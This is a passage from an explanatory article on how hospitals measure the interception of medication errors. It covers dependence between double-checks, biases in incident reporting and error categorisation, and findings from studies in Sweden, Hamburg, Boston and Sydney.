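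If a hospital tested the nurse alone, on orders she knew nobody had checked, it would still find that she catches 40% of errors. Combining that with the pharmacist's 50% gives a combined rate of 70%, which is wrong. The formula for R is still valid, but r₂ has to be the nurse's rate for errors that the pharmacist has missed.

Published advice on double-checking often assumes a checker's reliability instead of calculating it from caught and missed errors. David U's *Double-Checking* (2003), a column in a Canadian pharmacy journal, reprints an ISMP article with an example in which 5% of dispensed drugs contain an error and a second person misses 5% of those errors, so 0.25% of dispensed drugs reach patients with an error. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* uses the same method to reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Both calculations assume that the checker catches 95% of errors, though both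 articles list reasons why a checker may do worse. Those in *Independent Double Checks* include excessive trust in the colleague and the belief that somebody else will catch any mistake.

That belief can affect the first checker too. If the pharmacist, knowing that a nurse will check later, catches only 40% of errors, and the nurse still catches 10% of the rest, then 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of errors reach patients. Together they stop 46%, less than the pharmacist used to stop alone.

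Two checks can fail together even when neither checker relies on the other. *Double-Checking* separates errors that arise in one person's mind, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that the task makes likely, such as misreading a badly displayed decimal point. A second person is unlikely to repeat the slip but may well misread the same screen. In the article's example, a pharmacist correctly calculated the volume of a drug for an infant as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68. A second pharmacist independently calculated 0.068 too, but when he compared the results, he read the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068 because he expected to see it.

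Some errors are also harder to spot than others. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 wrong orders are easy to catch and 500 are hard. The pharmacist catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. The nurse, given all 1,000, would catch 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. But the pharmacist has removed most of the easy ones, so 100 easy and 400 hard errors reach her, and she catches 70 + 40 = 110 of them, or 22%. Together they intercept 61% of the errors, rather than the 70% they would if she caught 40% of those that reached her, even though she checks just as carefully as before and doesn't rely on the pharmacist.

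The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), described in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, includes formulas for this kind of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite its five equations as one. If k is the chance that the second person fails when working independently, and a is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, then the second person's chance of failing after the first has failed is a + (1 − a)k. The nurse's interception rate is therefore 40% multiplied by (1 − a).

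| THERP level of dependence | a | Nurse catches | Pharmacist and nurse together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Low | 5% | 38% | 69% |
| Moderate | 14% | 34% | 67% |
| High | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The nurse whose catch rate fell to 10% has a dependence of 75%, between high and complete. The nurse left with the hard errors has a dependence of 45%, so a hospital can't tell from the number whether the problem is misplaced trust or difficult errors, and it would respond differently to each.

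Nobody knows which level suits a pharmacist and a nurse. Yang and Park note that the THERP handbook documented no basis for its values. They estimated their own from students running a simulated reactor start-up, and their results for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. The evidence is weak because each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, in which both actions failed only once or twice. They also had no direct measure of k, so they borrowed a value of 0.001 from another method. The students failed the first action of these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials, so 0.001 may be much too low for them, and some of the apparent dependence may come from inexperience instead.

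In practice, double-checks are rarely independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required checks but did only about 1% fully independently.

### Doubling the harm with the same barriers

The original hospital, where the nurse catches 40%, now starts to admit frailer patients, and h doubles from 5% to 10%. Its barriers haven't changed and still let 300 errors through, but 30 of them cause harm instead of 15.

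The hospital's barriers did not change, but anyone judging them by the number of harmed patients would conclude that they had become twice as bad. Harm rose less in the earlier case, from 15 to about 23, even though the nurse had stopped checking properly.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a decline in the nurse's reliability because the harm count hasn't changed. If the nurse's catch rate drops to 10% while better monitoring brings h down to 3.3%, 450 errors reach patients, but the number that cause harm is still 15.

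Doubling h also lowers the apparent interception rate from 94% to 92%. Staff report harmful errors much more often than harmless ones, so when more missed errors cause harm, more of them get into the records.

For most drugs, h is poorly known. Transfusion is an exception, because the frequencies of blood groups give the chance that a wrong unit is compatible. Jones and colleagues found few data on what errors actually did to patients, because researchers usually rate what an error could have done. For their model, they used a British study of 240 errors in intravenous infusions, 217 of them rated harmless, which puts h at about 10%. They also tried 1% and 25%. With the same barriers, the 1,000-order hospital would have 3 harmed patients if h were 1% and 75 if it were 25%.

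Even the 10% depends on what counts as harm. Jones and colleagues describe 9% of the errors in the same study as likely to need more monitoring or an intervention, and 0.4% as likely to cause temporary harm. If the 9% belong in Category D, they would count as harmless under the Council's index, and h would be 0.4%.

### Why a rising share of intercepted errors is ambiguous

If the share of intercepted errors in the hospital's reports rises from 94% to 96% next year, at least three different changes could have caused the increase.

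| What changed | True interception | Errors reaching patients | Reports of intercepted errors | Apparent interception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 70% | 300 | 420 | 94% |
| Better barrier: the nurse catches 55% | 78% | 225 | 465 | 96% |
| More errors: 500 extra, so obvious that staff catch 95% | 78% | 325 | 705 | 96% |
| More reporting: staff report 90% of intercepted errors | 70% | 300 | 630 | 96% |

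Only the better barrier protects more patients. The extra errors raise the share caught only if they are easier to catch, because more errors of the same mix would raise the counts but not the percentage. A new ordering screen that made it easy to enter absurd doses, for example, could have this effect. The Institute of Medicine's example of massive overdoses, which staff are less likely to give than modest ones, suggests that some errors are easier to catch than others. With these extra errors, the true interception rate also rises, but 25 more errors reach patients than before.

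Underreporting is a worse way to reach a high percentage. If managers start punishing mistakes, and staff respond by reporting no errors that reached the patient without harm and only half as many harmful ones, the apparent interception rate rises to 99%.

NCC MERP concludes that comparing organisations, or one organisation over time, by rates from voluntary reports is "of no value". ISMP agrees that such rates don't measure safety, but it still recommends that hospitals track their own reports of good catches and treat an increase as a good sign that staff are learning to speak up. That is reasonable if the increase comes from a change in reporting. In the table, though, good catches rose most at the hospital where doctors began to make more mistakes.

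The total number of reports is no better as a measure of reliability. U mentions an Australian study in which hospitals reported similar numbers of errors whether one nurse or two checked certain drugs. In the 1,000-order hospital, staff would file about 344 reports if the pharmacist worked alone. Adding the nurse, who stops another 200 errors, would raise the total to 446, because staff report intercepted errors much more readily than harmless ones that reached the patient.

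As'ad tries to resolve the ambiguity by reading several trends together. For example, he suggests that when near misses rise and harm falls or stays flat, interception and reporting have improved, provided that the denominators are stable. But the same pattern can appear when interception gets worse. If the hospital makes 1,500 errors instead of 1,000, the nurse catches only 10%, and h falls to 2%, reports of intercepted errors rise from 420 to 495 and reports of harm fall from 12 to 11, while true interception drops from 70% to 55%. As'ad's usual denominator, patient-days, would not reveal this because it measures the amount of care given, not the number of errors made. He presents his scheme as conceptual and not yet tested in practice.

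### The extra data that would separate the explanations

To find out whether doctors are making more errors, a hospital has to check orders before the pharmacist does. Reviewers could take a random sample of original orders each month and count the wrong ones. If they also sort the wrong orders by type of error, the hospital can calculate separate interception rates for massive and modest overdoses, and is less likely to mistake a change in the mix of errors for a change in the barrier's reliability.

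To find out whether the barriers have improved, the hospital needs a count of missed errors that doesn't depend on reports. The Council's statement recommends direct observation, chart reviews, and data from bar-code systems, infusion pumps and pharmacy interventions. As'ad would also record whether each error was found by a person, an alarm, the patient or chance. This helps to exclude lucky catches from the barrier's measured reliability, though the "person" category would still have to separate people whose job was to check from those who happened to notice.

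A hospital can estimate reporting probabilities by matching the errors observers find to incident reports. If observers find 100 harmless errors that reached patients and 5 of them appear in the reports, the reporting probability is 5%. The hospital can then divide its 14 reports (14.25 before rounding) by 0.05 to estimate that about 285 such errors occurred.

When the reporting probability is small, a small error in estimating it can change the corrected figure a lot. If the hospital knows only that staff report between 3% and 10% of harmless reached errors, those 14 reports could represent 475 errors or 143. The true interception rate could then be anywhere from 59% to 82%, even if the other two reporting probabilities were known exactly.

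## What hospital incident reports show and what they leave out

Hospitals know about most of their intercepted errors only because somebody chose to report them. MEDMARX, a database run by the United States Pharmacopeia, was one of the first large collections to use the Council's letters. US hospitals reported medication errors to it voluntarily, and its second annual report covered 41,296 errors from 184 facilities in 2000. According to Relias Media, 97% of these errors did no harm and 31% did not reach the patient.

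Category A, where no error has occurred yet, made up 8% of all reports, and it is unclear whether the 31% includes it. Hospitals intercepted 25% of the reported errors if it does, and 34% if it doesn't. Either way, more than half of all reports were about errors that reached the patient without causing harm.

Reports like these can be very useful for finding causes, even without an error rate. Omitted doses were the most common type of error in MEDMARX for the second year running, and one hospital noticed that many of its omissions were respiratory treatments. The patients were often out of the room for an X-ray or an examination. The hospital arranged for staff to visit patients in rotation, so that each patient was in the room when the treatment was due.

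AHRQ's national network is far larger, with 3,766,017 events in its *Generic Dashboard* from January 2010 to the end of 2025. These include falls and pressure injuries as well as medication errors. The total combines incidents, near misses and unsafe conditions, and AHRQ warns that the data cannot show how common any of them are. Hospitals choose whether to report to a patient safety organisation, and the organisation chooses whether to pass the reports on. The first dashboards drew on about 15% of the listed organisations, according to AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards* (2019). Half of the reports in that release had taken more than 595 days to get from the hospital's files to the national database, as AHRQ noted in its 2019 chartbook.

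The number of reports submitted each year says little about safety. AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbooks* lists 481,300 reports submitted during 2021 and 59,565 during 2022, a fall of 88% that is too large for safer American hospitals to explain. The 2023 edition added a breakdown of the actions that prevented near misses, which is more useful for judging barriers.

### Errors by stage in 19 Swedish hospitals

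Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman (2020), in *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, compared the category letters given to errors that arose at different stages. They collected six months of incident reports from each hospital, excluded those about storage, supply and the control of narcotics, and kept 775. Cottell read all 775 and graded 740. The table leaves out two Category A reports.

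| Stage | Reports | B | C | D | E and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 301 | 177 (59%) | 84 (28%) | 28 (9%) | 12 (4%) |
| Medication list | 82 | 55 (67%) | 18 (22%) | 8 (10%) | 1 (1%) |
| Preparation | 27 | 7 (26%) | 18 (67%) | 2 (7%) | 0 |
| Administration | 330 | 47 (14%) | 223 (68%) | 45 (14%) | 15 (5%) |

(Cottell and colleagues print a total of 349 for Category C, but their stages add up to 343, and only 343 brings the whole table to 740.)

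58.8% of the prescribing errors were intercepted before reaching the patient, compared with 14.2% of the administration errors. This is consistent with a wrong prescription having more checks ahead of it than a mistake made at the bedside. After the last check, only the patient can notice the error, and may notice it too late. In one of the Swedish cases, a doctor prescribed 15 mg of methotrexate a day instead of 15 mg a week, and the patient realised this only after swallowing the pills.

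The gap is surprisingly large, though. If each check caught 14% of the errors that reached it, it would take about six checks in a row to stop 59%, and few prescriptions go through that many. So either the earlier checks are much better than the last one, or something besides the number of checks contributes to the gap.

Reporting habits could lead nurses to file mostly B reports (intercepted errors) about prescribing and mostly C reports (errors that reached the patient without harm) about administration, even if both kinds of error faced equally good checks. Nurses wrote 125 of the 128 reports that Cottell and colleagues examined for causes, and they often reported doctors' mistakes. A nurse who spots a wrong dose on a prescription can file a B report about somebody else's mistake. If she misses it, quite possibly nobody will ever spot it. Her own mistakes tend to produce C reports instead.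 If she takes the wrong box off the shelf and puts it back, she may not think of it as an incident, but if she notices after giving the tablet, she has a C to report.

Some of the grades are also doubtful. Cottell and colleagues define B as an error in which "the medication did not reach the patient", which lets omissions count as intercepted errors. In one of their examples of a B, nobody had prescribed a patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, that day or the day before. If the patient went without the drug on the first day, the error reached the patient and belongs in C or higher. They put a missed dose of antibiotics in C, so they seem to have graded omissions differently depending on who forgot. Missing prescriptions were the second most common prescribing error, with 67 reports. If all 67 were graded B but should have been C, the share of prescribing errors intercepted would fall from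 59% to 37%.

The administration figure may be too high for a different reason. Another example of an error graded B is an antibiotic infusion that nobody signed for. If the nurse gave the infusion correctly but forgot to sign, nobody intercepted anything. Without the 27 reports of missed signatures at this stage, as few as 20 of the remaining 303 errors (7%) would be in B. Regrading would therefore lower both figures but leave a wide gap between them. The bias from reporting habits is harder to remove because it depends on errors that nobody wrote down.

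### Early and late checks in Hamburg

*The impact of pharmacists' interventions within the Closed Loop Medication Management process* (Berger, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) is based on pharmacists' records of their own corrections instead of incident reports. Most wards at the university hospital in Hamburg use a "closed loop", in which a doctor prescribes electronically, a pharmacist checks and releases the order, the pharmacy packs each dose for the individual patient, and a nurse gives the dose and records it electronically. Nine pharmacists logged everything they corrected or advised on during five working days of their choice in November 2021. They classed 1,295 of these interventions as medication errors.

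Six of the pharmacists checked new prescriptions twice a day and logged 1,125 errors, of which 56.5% were in Category B. The other three worked in adult intensive care and stem cell transplant units, where they reviewed each patient's drugs on ward rounds several times a week. They logged 170 errors, of which 68.2% were in Category C.

The two groups of pharmacists intervened at similar rates, 21 and 24 errors per 100 medication reviews, so those in the loop don't appear to have been better at catching errors. The obvious difference is when they reviewed the orders. A pharmacist who sees an order before the first dose leaves the pharmacy can catch an error while it is still category B. If she first sees Tuesday's order on Thursday, the patient may have had the wrong dose for two days, in which case the same error is category C.

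The patients in intensive care were also sicker, and the prescribing software there had only rudimentary dose checks, so the pharmacists may have met a different mix of errors. Berger and colleagues also cite unpublished figures from 2019, in which two-thirds of the errors logged by five Hamburg pharmacists were in category B. For 47 pharmacists elsewhere in Germany, the largest category was C, at 42%. This fits the timing explanation, but the hospitals surely differed in more than timing.

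The study does not include errors that pharmacists overlooked, so the 56.5% is not an interception rate. The pharmacists graded each error when they intervened but could not resolve the problem in 1.7% of cases, so an error graded B may occasionally have reached the patient afterwards.

One of the Hamburg errors was a tenfold overdose of colchicine, a gout drug. The software raised an alert, the doctor ignored it, and a pharmacist caught the order before the patient received any of the drug. Berger and colleagues think the dose would probably have killed the patient. The error is in Category B, together with every trivial slip that a pharmacist corrected in time. The hospital would need the full report to see that the pharmacist's check stopped the error after the alert had failed to.

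### Who stopped the errors at Cedars-Sinai

Researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, studied what stops errors in intensive care. They analyzed 288 near misses, in the narrow sense of events that did not reach the patient, that staff there had reported in 2024, and published the results in *The Joint Commission Journal on Quality and Patient Safety*. According to the trade magazine 24x7, nurses stopped 41% of the near misses, bar-code scanners helped stop 31%, and other equipment accounted for about 1%. In 15%, the researchers could not tell who or what had intervened.

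These percentages are shares of the errors that were caught. Without a count of the errors that nurses and scanners missed, we cannot calculate how reliable either is. The reports may also leave out many errors caught by pharmacists, who may treat correcting an order as routine work and not file a near-miss report.

The nurses' 41% also includes different kinds of catch. Tara Cohen, the study's corresponding author, lists routine medication safety checks, following up on irregular orders, and helping care teams communicate. A routine check is a planned recovery, but a nurse who follows up on an odd-looking order may be doing her assigned check or may just have happened to notice it. A scanner works only if a nurse uses it and heeds its warning, so whether she or the device gets the credit is partly a matter of convention.

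### Do raters agree on the letters?

All of these figures depend on people choosing the right category. For *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, the United States Pharmacopeia wrote to all 550 contacts in the MEDMARX user database, and 101 of them graded the same 27 written scenarios. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

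κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if they picked letters at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.81. If two raters would agree on 10% of cases by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agree on about 65%.

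When the researchers merged the nine categories into six, kappa rose to 0.74, which suggests that part of the disagreement was between categories with similar meanings. They had also randomly assigned participants to use the index alone, a paper version of the algorithm or a computer version, but this made no difference to agreement. That result is rather disappointing, because the Council had written the algorithm after delegates thought users needed a decision tree.

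Raters probably agree less on real reports. The participants were volunteers who already knew the system, and a written scenario can give a rater all the facts. A real report may be one line about an unsigned infusion, and the rater has to guess whether the patient got it.

A single kappa for the whole index can't show how often people confuse B with C. The distinction should be easy for most wrong drugs and wrong doses, because the patient either received the drug or didn't. The Swedish warfarin case suggests that omissions are harder to classify, and they are too common for a hospital to ignore. Harm may be at least as hard to distinguish from no harm. Cottell and colleagues assigned Category D to an incident in which staff had connected a patient with lung disease to air instead of oxygen. The patient's oxygen saturation fell to 74%, which is dangerously low, and returned to normal on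 oxygen. The Council's definition of harm includes impairment of physical function, so E looks like the better category.

### What staff see and what they report

*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of operating-room nurses at a large Chinese hospital. Of the 2,200 nurses in the analysis, 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the past twelve months, but only 478 of those (30.8%) had formally reported one.

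That percentage is the share of nurses who reported at least one near miss. A nurse who saw eight and reported one counts as a reporter, so the share of near misses that nurses reported is probably lower. Li and colleagues did not estimate it, because nurses gave their numbers in bands such as "2–5". Taking the middle of each band, and 12 for the few nurses who saw more than ten, gives roughly 6,600 sightings and 1,260 reports, or about one report for every five sightings. Because the bands are wide, the true share could be anywhere from under a tenth to over a third. Several nurses in the same operating room may also have seen the same event, so one report could cover several sightings.

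The survey used "near miss" in the broad sense, including harm avoided by chance. Li and colleagues say they adapted the definition from WHO's classification, but WHO limits the term to incidents that did not reach the patient. The 30.8% covers both intercepted errors and harmless errors that reached the patient, so we can't tell from it which kind nurses report more readily. Most of the events had little to do with drugs. The most common kind, seen by 47.3% of the nurses who had seen any, was a discrepancy in the count of instruments, sponges or needles.

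Of the 2,200 nurses, 63% agreed that fear of blame kept them from reporting, 57% cited lack of time, and 56% feared damage to their working relationships. Only 36% found the process easy, and 23% said they received feedback after a report. Nurses who rated the reporting system one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of having reported something, after adjustment for workload, experience and other factors. It is unclear whether a better system leads nurses to report or reporting leads them to rate the system higher, because a nurse who has never filed a report has had little chance to get feedback on one. But the association held when Li and colleagues left the feedback question out, so convenience probably matters too.

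As'ad cites estimates that voluntary systems capture as few as 5% to 10% of patient safety incidents, and thinks near misses are especially likely to go unreported. The Hamburg pharmacists show that this depends on who records the incidents. They logged their catches as part of a project they had joined, and presumably left few out.

### Good-catch programmes

Many hospitals try to reduce this underreporting with "good catch" programmes, which thank or reward staff for reporting an error they stopped. Diane Cousins, by then a vice president at the United States Pharmacopeia, told Relias Media that a high number of reports might mean only that a hospital was better at reporting, and that more reports make it easier to predict what will go wrong next. The Chinese survey gives these programmes some indirect support, since thanking staff is a form of feedback and few nurses were getting any.

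Programmes that reward staff for stopping errors give nothing to a nurse who reports having given a wrong dose that did no harm. A successful programme can therefore raise the apparent interception rate even if the barriers that stop errors have not changed. Hospitals could avoid this fairly easily by also thanking staff who report their own harmless errors.

### Why error rates can't be compared

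The founders of MEDMARX thought that hospitals could immediately use it to compare themselves with each other. Cousins explained to Relias Media why this did not work. Some hospitals punish people who report errors, so their data are never complete. Hospitals also define errors differently and look for them in different ways, and direct observation gives a very different rate from a telephone hotline. Their patients differ too, and an error in an elderly patient is more likely to end badly. A benchmark also implies that some rate of error is acceptable, and she was not sure that health care was ready to say so.

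In its statement on medication error rates, the Council calls such comparisons worthless because of much the same differences in culture, definitions, patients and detection methods. The collections in this section show that these objections apply equally to the share of errors in Category B.

| Collection | How an error got on file | Share that did not reach the patient |
|---|---|---|
| MEDMARX, 2000 | A hospital submitted it voluntarily | 31% |
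| 19 Swedish hospitals | A member of staff, usually a nurse, reported it | 39% |
| Hamburg, closed-loop wards | A pharmacist corrected it | 57% |
| Cedars-Sinai intensive care | Somebody reported it as a near miss | 100% |

The share of errors intercepted is higher when the data are collected closer to the moment an error is caught. Cedars-Sinai has the highest share in the last column because its researchers selected only errors that did not reach the patient, so the column can't be used to rank hospitals.

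### A model for reading near-miss reports

In his 2026 framework, As'ad tries to get dependable information from these reports anyway. He calls it a maturity model because a hospital starts with simple measures and adds harder ones as its data improve. At the first level, staff record whether each event reached the patient and how someone detected it, and the hospital tracks near misses per 1,000 patient-days. At the second, the hospital replaces patient-days with a denominator that suits the work, such as 10,000 doses for the pharmacy or 1,000 units of blood for the transfusion service. This is an improvement, since each dose is at least an opportunity for a medication error.

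To separate real changes from noise, As'ad uses a control chart known as a u-chart. It plots the rate for each period between two limits, usually set at

ū ± 3√(ū ÷ n)

where ū is the average rate and n is the amount of care in the period. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed. His invented hospital has 10 near misses in a quarter with 50,000 patient-days, so ū is 0.2 per 1,000 and n is 50. The limits come out at about 0.01 and 0.39, or between 0.5 and 19.5 near misses a quarter. Reports could therefore fall from 10 to 1, or almost double, without setting off a signal. With so few reports the chart protects managers from overreacting, but it will miss most of what they would want to know.

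The third level weights each near miss by the worst harm it could reasonably have caused, from 1 for minor to 5 for catastrophic. The ten near misses in the example, five minor, three moderate, one major and one catastrophic, add up to an index of 19. This deals with the colchicine problem, because a lethal overdose now counts five times as much as a trivial slip. But the index is a sum, so it grows with reporting. If staff reported ten more minor near misses, it would rise to 29 and the hospital would look more dangerous. The index also leaves out how someone detected the error, although the hospital has recorded this since the first level, so an overdose that a pharmacist caught on review scores the same as one discovered by chance.

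As'ad also asks whether the hospital acted on what it learned. In his example, it carried out corrective actions for 3 of the 10 near misses within 90 days, and 2 of the 3 were still in place at 180 days. He says this measures the hospital's response and doesn't show that the actions reduced harm. This measure is probably the most useful part of the model because it doesn't depend on how many errors went unreported.

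His guidance on trends is less convincing. When near misses and harm both fall, he suggests that staff have grown tired of reporting and advises managers to check their culture surveys and the completeness of their harm data. That may often be right, but a better prescribing system that prevented errors would produce the same pattern.

Besides voluntary reports, the framework collects errors that staff mention at daily meetings and discrepancies that auditors find. All of these go into the same reporting system, but As'ad's list of data fields has none for how an event entered it. A month with an audit could therefore look like a month with more errors, and the hospital would be unable to match audited errors against staff reports.

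## What observers and chart reviewers found when they looked for errors themselves

A hospital that relies on incident reports misses errors that nobody noticed. Researchers in Boston and Sydney looked for errors themselves by reading patients' records, then checked how many of the errors staff had caught. In Sydney, they also followed nurses on their drug rounds and checked how many errors staff had reported.

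### Reading charts and watching nurses

A chart reviewer, usually a nurse, pharmacist or doctor, looks for mistakes in a patient's orders, medication sheets and test results. If a doctor prescribed potassium to a patient in kidney failure, the reviewer can find the error in the record whether or not anyone noticed it at the time. If the record also shows that somebody changed the order before the first dose, the reviewer can count the error as intercepted. Because the same search finds both caught and missed errors, it provides a total for calculating the share that were intercepted, which incident reports lack.

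The record is little help when a nurse draws up the wrong dose and signs for the right one. To find these errors, an observer follows the nurse and writes down the drug, strength, dose and route of everything she gives, ideally without seeing the orders. A second person later compares the notes with the orders and counts each mismatch as an error. Because the notes also include correct doses, the errors can be reported as a rate per dose. But an observer at the bedside mostly sees errors that got past earlier checks, and learns little about those the pharmacy caught.

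### Caught and missed errors in two Boston hospitals

Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995), in *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, followed all 4,031 adult admissions to 11 medical and surgical units in two Boston hospitals over six months. Study nurses visited each unit at least once a day, asked staff about errors and read every patient's record. When they found a possible error, an investigator from the same profession interviewed the people involved. The investigators promised confidentiality and found staff willing and even eager to talk.

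The study covered only errors that could injure someone. An adverse drug event is an injury from a drug. A potential adverse drug event is an error that could have injured the patient but did not, because someone intercepted it or by chance. The investigators found 247 injuries, of which 70 came from errors, and 194 potential injuries. Staff had intercepted 83 of the 194. The 264 events that involved errors therefore divide like this:

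| What happened | Events | Share | Nearest NCC MERP letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff intercepted the error | 83 | 31% | B |
| The error reached the patient without injury | 111 | 42% | C and D |
| The error reached the patient and caused injury | 70 | 27% | E to I |

The barriers stopped 31% of the dangerous errors that the investigators found. Counting every uninjured patient as a success would have raised the figure to 73%, because another 42% of the errors reached the patient without causing injury. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998), a trial of computerised ordering, avoided this mistake by counting every dangerous error that reached the patient as a failure, whether or not it caused injury.

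Of the 181 errors that reached patients, 39% caused injury. This is much higher than the 5% or 10% in the earlier examples because the investigators had left out errors that could not hurt anyone. A companion study, *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995), looked for medication errors of every kind, using pharmacists' reports and nurses' reviews of all charts and medication sheets. Only about 1 in 100 of those errors caused an injury, and about 7 in 100 could have.

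In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (1995), Leape, Bates and colleagues traced the same 264 events to 334 errors and sorted the errors by stage.

| Stage | Errors | Intercepted | Reached the patient, no injury | Reached the patient, injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) | 26 | 41 |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 (33%) | 25 | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 | 4 |
| Administration | 126 | 2 (2%) | 84 | 40 |

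The Swedish incident reports showed a similar pattern, with 59% of prescribing errors and 14% of administration errors intercepted. Nurses' habit of reporting doctors' mistakes could partly explain those percentages. The Boston investigators also relied on what nurses told them, but they read the charts themselves and still found the gap, so reporting habits are unlikely to explain all of it. The mix of errors doesn't explain it either. Among wrong doses, staff intercepted 35 of the 50 that arose in ordering and 2 of the 34 that arose in administration.

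When counting the errors in this table, Leape and colleagues recorded three if a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, because each of them could have prevented it. Some of the 126 administration errors are therefore failures to notice someone else's mistake. This hardly affects the conclusion, because there were only 70 more errors than events. Even if all 70 were duplicates at the administration stage, staff would have intercepted only 2 of the remaining 56 errors, or 4%.

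Nurses made 86% of all the interceptions and pharmacists 12%. Similar percentages at Cedars-Sinai could not show how reliable either group was, because the researchers had no count of missed errors. The Boston researchers did have that count, and found that nurses caught 55 of the 130 ordering errors and pharmacists caught 8. Pharmacists therefore stopped 6% of the errors if they saw all 130, or 11% if nurses had already removed their 55. Nurses stopped between 42% and 45%, again depending on who looked first. The pharmacists' rate may have been lower partly because they sometimes lacked the test results needed to recognise a bad order.

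Doctors wrote 15 orders for drugs to which the patient had a recorded allergy. Nurses stopped 10 of these orders and gave the drug in the other 5, although hospital staff were supposed to check for allergies at every stage. In some cases, the doctor had ordered the drug immediately below a note of the allergy at the top of the order sheet.

All these rates depend on how completely the investigators found both caught and uncaught errors. Leape and colleagues think the true interception rate may be considerably higher, because some catches leave no trace. For example, a nurse may question a wrong order over the telephone, and the doctor may correct it before the nurse writes it down. If there was one unrecorded catch for each of the 63 recorded at the ordering stage, the interception rate there would be 65% instead of 48%. But if every catch was recorded and the investigators found only half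 of the uncaught ordering errors, the rate would be 32%.

The data are also from 1993, when doctors wrote most of the faulty orders by hand. Hospitals with electronic prescribing have different errors and barriers, so for them the order of the stages is a better guide than the percentages.

### From error to incident report in Sydney

An error gets into an incident system only if someone notices it and then decides to report it. The reporting probability is therefore the product of two rates:

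share of errors reported = share that staff detect × share of detected errors that they report

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, measured how often staff at two large teaching hospitals in Sydney detected and reported medication errors. They audited 3,291 patient records for prescribing errors and for evidence that staff had detected them. Observers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses. The researchers then searched the hospitals' incident systems for the errors they had found.

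Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, repeated the comparison at two Australian children's hospitals with data from 2016 to 2020.

| | Two teaching hospitals | Two children's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Records audited | 3,291 | 7,785 |
| Prescribing errors found | 12,567 | 11,302 |
| Share of these that staff reported | 0.12% | 0.32% |
| Prescribing errors rated potentially harmful | 539 | 2,224 |
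| Of these, detected by staff | 118 (21.9%) | 580 (26.1%) |
| Of these, reported | 7 (1.3%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Doses observed | 7,451 | 5,137 |
| Errors seen | 2,043 doses with at least one | 2,883 errors |
| Of these, reported | 0 | 0 |

In the teaching hospitals, staff detected 21.9% of the potentially harmful prescribing errors. They reported 7 of the 118 they detected (5.9%), which was 1.3% of all such errors. Low detection and low reporting call for different remedies. If staff reported every error they noticed, a hospital would still learn of only about 22% of these errors.

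The 21.9% is the share of errors that staff had noticed, according to the record, not the share they intercepted. Staff can notice a wrong prescription after the patient has taken several doses, so some of the 118 errors may have reached the patient. Staff may also have detected some of the other 421 errors without recording them, as the researchers concede in *What are incident reports telling us?*, a summary for the international healthcare quality society ISQua. The Boston investigators asked nurses every day what they had caught, which may be one reason their figure for ordering errors was more than twice as high.

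A hospital can't use the zeros in the last row to correct its report counts, because the correction divides by the reporting probability. The zeros only put an upper limit on that probability. When none of n cases has been reported, the true reporting probability is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. For 2,043 faulty administrations, this limit is about 0.15%, so a single report could represent 700 faulty administrations or many more.

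Staff left most of the harmful errors unreported too. Of the 2,883 administration errors in the children's hospitals, 144 had harmed a child, and staff reported none of them. They reported 4 of the 40 prescribing errors that had caused harm, or 10%. That is about thirty times the rate for all prescribing errors in those hospitals, but far below the 80% assumed for harmful errors in the 1,000-order example. Some of the harm may have been mild, or hard to distinguish from the child's illness, so staff may report deaths and serious injuries much more reliably. But a hospital can't conclude from a small number of reported harmful errors that few errors harmed its patients.

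Of the 2,883 administration errors, 144 caused harm. That is 5%, which happens to match the value of h in the same example. Nearly all the others presumably reached the patient without causing harm. They were the largest group the observers found, but the incident systems had no record of them.

Of the two teaching hospitals, the one with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors at audit. ISQua's summary cites this as support for the idea that encouraging reports helps build a safer culture. Two hospitals are too few to support that idea, because one of them had to have more errors and it could easily have been either. The comparison does show that ranking hospitals by their incident reports can put them in the wrong order. In the children's hospitals, staff at one site detected more prescribing errors than staff at the other, but reporting rates were similar, so the incident systems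 did not reveal the difference.

### Does a second nurse catch errors?

Observation is especially useful for studying double-checks because signatures on a chart show that two nurses took part, but not how they checked. In 2016, seven trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. (The administration figures for the children's hospitals probably come largely from the same observations, since the dose counts are almost identical.) Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most drugs independently, without the first nurse saying what the result should be.

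The policy applied to 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check, in which one nurse told the other what to expect | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

In a primed check, one nurse might hold up a syringe and say that it contains 5 mg of morphine, and the other looks and agrees. The second nurse tends to see what she has just been told is there.

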